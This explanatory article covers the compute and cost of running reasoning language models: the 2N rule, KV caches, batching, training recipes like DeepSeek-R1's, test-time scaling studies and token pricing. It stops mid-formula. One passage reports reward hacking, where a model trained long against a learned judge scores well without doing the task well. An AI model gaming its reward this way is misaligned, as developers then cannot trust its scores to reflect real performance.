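# Inference-time computation in reasoning models: serving cost and safety filtering

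## How a language model is run and what it costs

Inference-time compute is the computation a trained language model performs each time someone uses it, while training compute is the computation the developer uses before release. Early chatbots needed little computation per answer because they responded directly, in a few hundred words. Reasoning models, which OpenAI brought to market with o1 in 2024, write long stretches of intermediate text before they answer, so the quality of an answer now depends partly on how much computation the provider uses for each question. Providers also run safety filters over the same traffic, and these need computation too. The cost of both depends on how a model runs on its hardware.

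### Tokens, parameters and the 2N rule

Before a model can process text, software cuts it into tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so 100 tokens make about 75 words.

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and using the model doesn't change them. In one run of the calculation, called a forward pass, the hardware multiplies numerical representations of the tokens so far by the parameters, layer after layer, to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software then picks a likely token, appends it to the text and starts another pass.

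In a forward pass each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts it. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N arithmetic operations for every token that it reads or writes. The rule is older than today's chatbots. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the fuller formula

operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

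where the context length is the number of tokens in play and the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The second term covers attention, the part of the calculation in which a token draws on the tokens before it. It grows with the text, but it stays a fairly small share of the total as long as the context is shorter than about twelve times the width.

The same paper puts training at about 6N operations per token, because training adds a backward pass that takes twice as much computation as the forward one. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training, running it has therefore taken as much computation as training it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, reports that the total cost of running models has already grown comparable to the cost of training them, and in some cases exceeds it.

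Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many parallel blocks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, N in the 2N rule counts only active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, so it needs 98 billion operations per token, or 98 trillion for a 1,000-token answer. Nvidia's GB300 chip can perform up to 15,000 trillion operations a second at 4-bit precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* (2026), a benchmark report from a chip-industry research firm. At that rate, the whole answer would take under seven milliseconds if the model fit on one chip, which it does not. In the firm's measurements, a user on economically run hardware receives roughly 16 to 36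 tokens a second, so the answer takes half a minute to a minute.

### One request, step by step

Most of that gap comes from memory. Suppose a user sends in an 8,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary.

In the first phase, prefill, the model processes all 8,000 input tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the summary. In the second phase, decode, the model needs a separate forward pass for each further token, because each token depends on the ones before it. The remaining 999 tokens of the summary therefore take 999 passes, one after another.

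Without stored results, each of those passes would have to process the entire text again. Attention needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a "key" and a "value". These do not change once computed, so the server stores them in the KV cache. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step reads all of it and adds one entry. With the cache, the work in the model's main layers grows in proportion to the number of tokens rather than to its square, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

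The server can keep the cache after a request ends. When the user asks a follow-up question, the server can reuse the stored history and process only the new tokens, which *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls "append prefill". The server can also reuse the cache for instructions that open every conversation. Storage space is the obstacle, because a single cache can take up gigabytes until the user returns.

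### Why writing is slower than reading

A model's weights are far too big to stay next to the chip's arithmetic units, so the chip has to read them from memory again for every pass. Each read serves thousands of tokens during prefill, but only one token per user during decode.

The textbook chapter works this out for Google's TPU v5e chip, which can perform 197 trillion operations a second but load only 0.82 trillion bytes, a ratio of 240 operations per byte. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token. A pass over T tokens therefore performs about T operations per byte loaded, and the arithmetic units are fully busy only when T reaches 240. A single prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough. A decode step for one user has T = 1 and leaves more than 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

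Erdil puts the same point in a general formula. Let p be the bytes per parameter, B the bytes that the chip loads per second, C its operations per second, and b the number of requests that share a pass. For a model without experts, on one chip and with short texts,

time per decode step = the larger of pN/B and 2Nb/C

The first quantity is the time to load the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. They are equal when b = pC/2B. When b is smaller than this, adding another user does not make a step take longer.

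Epoch AI modeled a setup closer to commercial practice, in which Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs about 0.87 milliseconds to read them once. For a single user with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, prefill takes about one millisecond. Decode takes about 870 milliseconds, though its arithmetic alone would take less than one. These times are ideal. When Epoch AI fitted its performance model to 111 measured runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5, it found that real systems reach about 65% of the chips' rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and take another 5 milliseconds per token for communication and scheduling.

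A reasoning model generates its thinking tokens during decode, like any other output. It therefore does most of its extra work in the phase that uses the hardware least efficiently. It also keeps a larger cache in memory for longer, according to SemiAnalysis' *Reasoning model*.

### Batching

Loading the weights takes the same time for one user as for a hundred, so providers process many users' requests together in each pass, which is called batching. Without it, serving can cost a thousand times as much, according to Reiner Pope, a former Google engineer who now runs the chip startup MatX, in a blackboard lecture for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* (2026). Pope compares batching to a train timetable. A new pass starts about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, and a request that has just missed one waits for the next. This wait adds very little delay.

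Pope estimates that a sensible batch for a DeepSeek-style model is two to three thousand requests, about ten times the figure for the TPU example. The batch has to be larger because of the model's experts. In a large batch, nearly every expert is needed by at least one token, so the chips must load almost all the parameters, but the arithmetic for each token uses only a fraction of them. It therefore takes more tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy.

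The KV cache limits how far batching can go. Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, and the chip must read all the caches at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that attention during decode therefore stays limited by memory at any batch size. With long texts, the caches can take up more memory than the weights. The caches must also fit in the chip's memory. *PipeMax* (2026) reports that 512 requests of only 1,024 tokens each need about 133 gigabytes of cache on Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

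Three measures describe serving performance. *Time to first token* is the delay between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer. It is mostly queueing and prefill, but if the model hides its thinking, the user waits through that too. *Speed per user* is the number of tokens per second each user then receives. *Throughput* is the number of tokens per second the machine produces for all users combined. The provider's cost per token is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the tokens it produces in an hour, so higher throughput lowers that cost. Users notice only the delay and their own speed.

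How To Scale Your Model illustrates the trade-off between latency and throughput with a 13-billion-parameter model on eight TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of context per user and a fairly compact cache. Reading the weights takes about 4 milliseconds per step, however many users share the step, and reading each user's cache adds 0.2 milliseconds.

| Users per batch | Time per step | Speed per user (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Chip-seconds per 1,000 tokens |
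|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 ms | 240 | 240 | 33 |
| 8 | 5.6 ms | 179 | 1,429 | 5.6 |
| 32 | 10.5 ms | 95 | 3,048 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 17.0 ms | 59 | 3,757 | 2.1 |
| 240 | 53.0 ms | 19 | 4,529 | 1.8 |

Going from one user to eight cuts the cost of a token by a factor of six and slows each user by only a quarter. The trade-off then gets steadily worse. Going from 64 users to 240 cuts the cost by 17% and slows each user by two thirds. The last row is hypothetical, because its caches would need well over twice the memory that the eight chips have.

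Measurements on current hardware show the same tradeoff between speed and cost. When SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 chips, each chip handled 10,608 tokens a second with each user receiving 16 tokens a second, at a hardware cost of $0.07 per million tokens. At 36 tokens a second per user, a little over twice the speed, each chip's throughput fell to 2,036 tokens a second and the cost rose fivefold to $0.35. These figures count eight input tokens for each output token, so a million output tokens cost considerably more. Some companies charge customers extra for speed. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, cites coding assistants with a "fast mode" that delivers tokens at 2.5 times the speed for six times the price.

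The time to first token was 4.25 seconds in a run of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200 chips with 64 simultaneous requests of about 8,000 input tokens, which Morph's *InferenceX, explained* republishes. Each user then received 40 tokens a second. Keeping the first wait short is hard partly because prefill and decode compete for the same chips. If a server stops to process one user's long prompt, everyone else's answer stalls. Large providers therefore often run the two phases on separate machines and send the finished cache across the network. The split also lets them match the hardware to the work, since prefill needs fast arithmetic while decode needs large, fast memory, as *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains. On the decode machines, a new request takes a place in the batch as soon as another finishes, which is called continuous batching.

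Speculative decoding is a common way to generate more than one token per pass of the large model. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The acceptance rule ensures that the text has exactly the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone. Erdil finds that large models typically accept 70 to 90% of drafted tokens. At 80%, the modelled speed of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, doubles at the same cost per token. The method uses spare arithmetic capacity to reduce memory traffic, which is the bottleneck in decode, so it doesn't speed up prefill.

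### Alignment training and safety classifiers

Developers mainly use alignment training and safety classifiers to keep a model from giving harmful answers, and the two affect serving cost differently. Alignment training comes after the model has learned to predict text, and teaches it to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the main model's parameters to favour answers that the second model scores highly. A safety classifier is a separate model, or a small component attached to the main one, that judges whether an input or output is harmful so that the provider can block it. It does not change the main model's parameters. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026) describes developers training models to refuse before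 release and filtering inputs and outputs afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls such layering "defence-in-depth", which limits the damage when any single safeguard fails. An aligned model of the same size still needs 2N operations per token, so alignment training changes the running cost only by making answers longer or shorter. A classifier adds computation to every request it checks.

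## What reasoning models compute before they answer

Answer length matters most for reasoning models, which can write thousands of thinking tokens before the first word of the answer. By the 2N rule, the inference-time compute behind an answer, also called test-time compute, is roughly

compute per question ≈ 2N × (tokens read + tokens written), added up over all attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, provides figures for this formula. It describes an open-weight reasoning model that has 37 billion active parameters. The model wrote an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics competitions, which took about 650 trillion operations per problem. By the 6N rule, training its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens took as much computation as five billion such answers.

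A larger model also needs more computation per answer, because its higher N means more work for every token, even in an easy answer. Longer reasoning doesn't change N but increases the number of tokens, which can vary with the question. DeepSeek-R1 wrote fewer than 100 tokens for 1+1, under 7,000 for the simpler competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

Users can also get longer answers from an ordinary chatbot by telling it to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting that predates reasoning models. But prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, and a chatbot without further training rarely checks its steps or abandons a bad approach. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model of this kind, wrote 711 tokens per problem on the same competitions and solved 24.7%, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8%. DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison because it is a chatbot built on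 the same base model as R1. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem American high-school mathematics exam, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%.

### Why written steps help

A forward pass runs through the same number of layers no matter how hard the question is. Within a pass, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. To start more work from a finished result, the model has to write it out as a token, which the next pass reads in at the first layer.

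Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put a number on this limit for Google's open Gemma 3 models. They looked for the longest chain of elementary operations, such as single additions, that fits between one written token and the next when each operation needs the result of the one before. For the model with 27 billion parameters, the chain has at most

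11,322 + 20 × log₂(T)

operations, where T is the number of tokens in play. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. Writing a thousand tokens, on the other hand, lets the model run a thousand such chains one after another.

Most language models use a network design called the transformer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can if it writes T intermediate tokens first. If it must answer without writing those tokens, it can solve only problems that a machine working in parallel could solve in a fixed number of steps.

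They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition is easy to do in parallel, and a shallow network can manage it without intermediate steps. Repeated squaring, combining a series of permutations, and evaluating a logic circuit are harder to do in parallel because each step depends on the previous result. On these three, networks that answered directly needed many layers or failed altogether, while networks that wrote out their steps needed only a few.

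According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a model gains little if the number of reasoning steps grows with the logarithm of the input length (around ten steps for a thousand tokens), but it can solve harder sequential problems if the number is proportional to the input length. A larger model can't fully replace these steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that if the number of layers stays fixed, the network's width has to grow drastically with the input to achieve anything comparable. Extra layers do help, but a developer has to choose their number before training.

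These results describe what a network of a given shape can compute in principle. Some rest on widely believed but unproven conjectures in complexity theory, and none guarantees that training will find parameters that use the extra steps well.

### How training lengthens the reasoning

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plots the model's AIME accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning and, in a second chart, for reasoning about each question. Accuracy rises steadily in both charts, but the computation axes are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the computation. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME and GPT-4o solved 9%.

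OpenAI described its method for training o1 only as large-scale reinforcement learning. The essay *o1 a technical primer* calls the result implicit search, in which o1 explores possible solutions within its chain of thought without an explicit search algorithm.

DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. Its first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model that had learned only to predict text. Each training step went like this:

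1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. A response can run to 32,768 tokens.
2. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward. The response earns another reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.
3. The software compares each response's reward rᵢ with the rewards of all 16 responses to the same question: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
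4. Training adjusts the parameters so that responses with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 have the right format. Each correct response then gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

After 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses had also grown steadily, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. They probably grew because attempts with some checking and a second try were right more often, so training made them more common. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in the reasoning. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit after 8,200 steps, both length and accuracy jumped.

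R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward lowered performance slightly. The final training stage also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The recipe needs answers that a program can check. For tasks such as writing, a second model has to assign the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that long training against such a model leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model scores well without doing the task well. DeepSeek limited this part of the training to the last 400 steps.

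Other models can learn to reason this way by imitation, which takes less compute. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without using reinforcement learning on them. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME, well above the score of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

### One long chain, many attempts or guided search

A provider can use inference-time compute for one longer chain of reasoning, many parallel attempts at the same question, or a search guided by some measure of quality. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also lists multi-turn correction, in which a model reviews an answer it has already given.

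A group at Stanford and the University of Washington showed with a model called s1 that the length of a single chain is easy to manipulate. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the method. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, which forces the model to answer. To prolong the reasoning, the software suppresses that marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. Accuracy rose as s1 reasoned for longer. Training s1 took about seven GPU-hours. The drawback of a long chain is delay, since the model generates tokens one at a time.

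Parallel attempts can run at the same time, so they add a great deal of computation but much less delay. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a perfect checker finds a right answer whenever there is one. The chance of success with k attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.3, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.7^8, or about 0.06. At least one therefore succeeds about 94% of the time, but eight attempts use roughly eight times the output tokens of one.

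The chance p that an attempt is right varies from question to question. DeepSeek-R1 is right in 79.8% of single attempts on the 2024 AIME. At least one of 64 attempts was right on 27 of the 30 problems (90%), and all 64 failed on the other three. If p were 79.8% on every problem, 64 attempts would almost certainly have produced a right answer to all 30. Repetition helps only with questions that a model can already solve some of the time.

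A perfect checker is also rare outside formal proofs and well-tested code. The usual substitute is majority voting, in which the software picks the most common final answer. If 30% of attempts at a question give the right answer, 45% give the same wrong answer and 25% give various other wrong answers, voting becomes more likely to pick the common wrong answer as the number of attempts grows. If no single wrong answer came up in more than 5% of attempts, the right answer would usually win with the same 30%.

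Voting can raise or lower a model's score. A vote among 64 attempts raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME from 74% to 83%, but voting lowered its score on the biology questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, from 69.2% to 68.4%. GPT-4o's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. *Seer Self-Consistency* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 49.7% to 74.4% on the AIME, but only from 44.7% to 48.1% on GPQA Diamond. A multiple-choice test like GPQA has only three wrong options per question, so wrong attempts are more likely to agree with each other.

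Guided search evaluates candidate solutions instead of taking a vote. The simplest version ranks finished answers. When OpenAI used a trained scoring model to rank 1,000 o1 answers per problem, accuracy on the AIME reached 93%. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 could submit 50 programs per problem. OpenAI chose them using the public test cases, further tests written by the model and a learned score. The chosen programs earned 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for random selection. More elaborate methods, such as tree search, evaluate unfinished solutions to avoid spending computation on completing weak ones. If the evaluation is poor, guided search also discards good solutions and wastes the extra computation.

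### Two large comparisons

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared several of these methods under the same conditions. They ran eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on three sets of AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, generating more than thirty billion tokens.

No method was best everywhere, but majority voting over eight attempts was the most dependable. Beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps those the model itself rates most probable, did badly. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0% with beam search and 83.3% with voting. Qwen3-235B, a large model without reasoning training, scored 33.3% with beam search and 83.3% with voting. Widening the beam used more computation, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. These results do not count against search with a separately trained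 judge, because the probability a model assigns to text is a weak guide to whether the mathematics is correct.

The study also compared short and long responses to the same questions. In the table, "short" and "long" mean below or above each model's median response length, and the figures are the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
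| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 72 | 61 | 48 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 70 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92 | 85 | 48 | 53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 | 63 | 22 | 45 |
| Qwen3-235B (no reasoning training) | 90 | 52 | 51 | 20 |

On easy questions, short responses were better for every model. On hard ones, longer responses were better for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm explains the difference. R1's algorithm has a known bias related to response length, and Qwen3 used a different one. The evidence is thin, because a small model trained to imitate R1 did not share its pattern of doing better with short responses. The table also can't show that length causes errors. A model may keep writing because it has already made a mistake, in which case stopping it early would not produce the right answer.

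In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (October 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues asked whether a cheap model with extra computation can replace a strong one. They chose 350 tasks in advance: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 jobs in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 answered each task once. Five low-cost reasoning models answered once and then again with up to two or four times the token budget. A single answer to a mathematics or programming problem could already run to 131,072 tokens, so the extra computation was added to already long reasoning.

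With the double budget, a model gave two answers to a mathematics or programming problem, and a simple rule chose between them. With the quadruple budget, it either gave three answers and judged them, or criticized and revised its first answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the strongest of the five models. The table lists tasks solved and average cost per task.

| Tasks | Opus 5.5, once | Flash, once | Flash, best result with extra computation |
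|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | 57 ($0.103) | 46 ($0.051) | 52 ($0.176) |
| Programming (100) | 93 ($0.028) | 99 ($0.013) | 99 ($0.027) |
| App workflows (160) | 148 ($0.097) | 78 ($0.020) | 82 ($0.020) |
| Command line (30) | 13 ($1.930) | 3 ($0.307) | 3 ($0.363) |

In mathematics, extra computation closed about half the gap between Flash and Opus, but Flash then cost 70% more per problem than Opus. At DeepSeek's off-peak rates, which are about half the price, it would have cost slightly less than Opus. In programming, Flash did at least as well as Opus without extra computation, though Opus lost six points because the test machine lacked a common software library. On the app and command-line tasks, extra computation barely changed Flash's results. Each configuration ran only once per task, and Flash's gain of six mathematics problems is not statistically significant after correcting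 for the study's many comparisons.

Yang and colleagues also located where the extra computation went to waste. When a model generates several candidates,

chance of success = chance that some candidate is right × chance of submitting a right one if there is one

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k describes only the first factor, the chance that at least one candidate is right. The five models made 500 attempts at programming problems, with three candidates per attempt, and at least one candidate was right in 457 attempts. When the model judged its own candidates, it submitted a right one in only 376, which was 8.6 percentage points worse than answering once. The judging step often returned no choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437. Running the candidates on the examples printed with each problem, instead of having the model judge them, raised the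 total to 453 and lowered the cost.

Revision can lose right answers too. If a share p of first answers is right, and revision repairs a share r of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × d

If revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, it raises accuracy when the model starts below 80% and lowers it when the model starts above 80%. On the app tasks, where a wrong action may be impossible to undo, pausing every two steps for a self-review cut Flash's successes from 78 to 55.

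### Where more thinking stops helping

Even on problems that suit long reasoning, the gains shrink and then stop. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two models with 32 billion parameters on 60 AIME problems, with thinking budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. One of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 28.2% with 500 tokens and 37.8% with 2,000. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the best length differs from problem to problem and that performance declines beyond it.

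On some tasks, more reasoning makes answers worse almost from the start. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a study led by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to produce this effect. In the simplest, the model is told about an apple and an orange, given some irrelevant statistics and asked how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, and 85 to 90% right with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. Its reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant details, as if everything in the prompt had to be useful.

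OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distractions, but did poorly when a trivial question resembled a famous paradox, because it tried to solve the paradox. It did better when added distractions obscured the resemblance. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

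The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by requesting a larger or smaller budget or by letting the model decide and ranking five responses to each question by length. The second method produced the most dramatic fall in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 on the counting task with five distractions. This method has the same weakness as the comparison of short and long responses, because confusion may make a response longer. The decline for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence because it also appeared when the researchers set the budget.

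Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests, so the effect depends on the kind of question. It also depends on training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes audio models whose performance fell or fluctuated as they reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with reasoning length up to a peak. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak slightly, to 77.1%, and moved it to a chain of only 35 to 40 tokens.

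The newer models Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B make better use of long reasoning on hard questions than DeepSeek-R1 does, but they too are less accurate in their longer responses to easy ones. For agents, which act over many steps in software, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study that covered 36 combinations of model, agent software and test. In 21 of them, a higher reasoning setting gave the same or lower accuracy.

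## What thinking tokens cost the provider and the customer

The cost of a reasoning model can be measured per token, per answer or per completed task, and a model can be cheap by one measure and expensive by another. Price lists give only the cost per token. The cost per answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes, and the cost per completed task depends on how often the answers are right. The provider's own cost differs from what the customer pays because it depends on how many requests share the hardware.

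### The bill for one answer

Providers charge one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. Thinking tokens count as output, even if the customer never sees them:

price of an answer = input tokens × input price + (thinking tokens + visible tokens) × output price

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and has since cut both prices (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). At the launch prices, a 1,000-token question costs $0.005 and a 500-token visible answer costs $0.015, for a total of $0.02. If the model first writes 8,000 thinking tokens, they add $0.24 at the output price, so the customer pays $0.26, or 13 times as much, for the same 500 visible tokens.

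Thinking makes up 92% of that bill, which is typical. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) calculated this share for a range of commercial and open models on seven benchmarks and found a median of 94.7% among the runs with reasoning. Even short tasks can produce a lot of hidden reasoning. *Switchcraft* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, wrote an average of 272 output tokens when choosing which software tool to call, of which 206 were hidden reasoning.

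For agents, the formula needs a term for cached input. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, and providers charge much less for input whose KV cache they have kept. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down spending on coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost. Woolf puts cached input at 96 to 99% of what coding agents spend, which is close to its share of the tokens in this breakdown but far above its share of the cost.

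### Cheaper tokens, dearer answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the cost of running eight reasoning models on the same tasks. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more in total. That figure comes from the second version of the paper, which added agent tasks. In the first version, which used nine tasks, it was 21.8%.

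Google, for example, charged $3 per million output tokens for Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI charged $14 for GPT-5.2. Over the nine tasks, Flash cost $643 and GPT-5.2 cost $527. On one AIME problem that both models solved, Flash wrote 12,335 output tokens and GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023, although their visible answers were about equally long. The output cost 3.7 cents for Flash and 1.4 cents for GPT-5.2. When Chen and colleagues left thinking tokens out of the bills, the number of reversals fell by 70%. Their most extreme case, a 28-fold difference, is less informative because it compares Flash with a model that did not use extended thinking. The largest gap between Flash and GPT-5.2 on a single task was about sixfold.

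Customers also can't predict the price of an answer. When Chen and colleagues sent the same query to the same model repeatedly, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

A small model can need more computation per answer than a large one. *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of token efficiency, reports that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% of the problems right. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters, averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. By the 2N rule, the small model used about 2,100 trillion operations per problem and the large one about 890 trillion. The small model therefore used about seven times as much computation per correct answer.

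Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compares the token use of open and closed models. The company, which develops open models, ran the tests in the summer of 2025. It gave each model five trivial knowledge questions (such as the capital of Australia), six mathematics problems and a handful of logic puzzles, and ran each one five times. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap was widest on the knowledge questions, where open models used about three times as many tokens on average and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many. In mathematics and logic, open models used less than twice as many.

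On the knowledge questions, this verbosity often cancelled out the open models' lower token prices. In mathematics and logic, the cost of an answer mostly followed the price per token. Openness does not make a model verbose, since OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was among the most economical models tested. On a problem about apple trees, it wrote 268 thinking tokens on average, while a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote 3,104. The OpenAI model wrote in clipped phrases and rechecked its result less often. Nous Research suggests that closed developers shorten the reasoning to reduce serving costs, while open developers aim for benchmark scores. The test covers fewer than twenty questions, and newer models have replaced most of those it compared.

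### Cost per completed task

Wrong answers cost money too. If an attempt can succeed or fail,

cost per correct answer = average cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that are right

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured this on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, using each model's default settings in July 2026.

| Model | Correct | Average cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer | Costliest attempt |
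|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $1.99 |

Dividing cost by the success rate changes little here because all three models are nearly always right. The ratio also doesn't show what the last few correct answers cost. Fable solved two more problems than Terra and cost $5.78 more for the set, or $2.89 for each additional correct answer. With only 30 problems, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Fable's median attempt cost $0.10, less than half its average, because a few long chains of thought account for much of its total cost.

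On harder tasks, cost per solved task can be misleading. In the comparison of Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash described above, Opus cost $4.45 per solved command-line task and Flash cost $3.07, but Flash solved ten fewer tasks. A customer who needs those ten done can't get them from Flash at $3.07 each.

Thinking can also raise both accuracy and the cost of a correct answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters with and without thinking. Thinking raised accuracy from 53.0% to 77.1% and the average answer length from 1,943 tokens to 8,728. Each correct answer therefore took about 11,300 tokens with thinking and 3,700 without. The extra tokens are worth buying if a wrong answer is expensive or if the model can't answer the question otherwise.

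### What a long chain does to the hardware

The price of a token can be far above the cost of producing it. Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, ran open models on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. They put the server's total cost over five years at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about 0.63 cents per second. Qwen3.5-397B produced 44,400 tokens a second, so a million tokens cost $0.14 to produce, compared with a cloud price of $3.60. For Gemma 4 31B, the production cost was $0.19 and the cloud price was $0.37. These production costs are for a server that is always busy, and they exclude the cost of developing the model.

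It also uses one average cost for all tokens, although later tokens in a long chain cost more to produce than early ones. The reason is the KV cache, whose size follows from a model's published configuration:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

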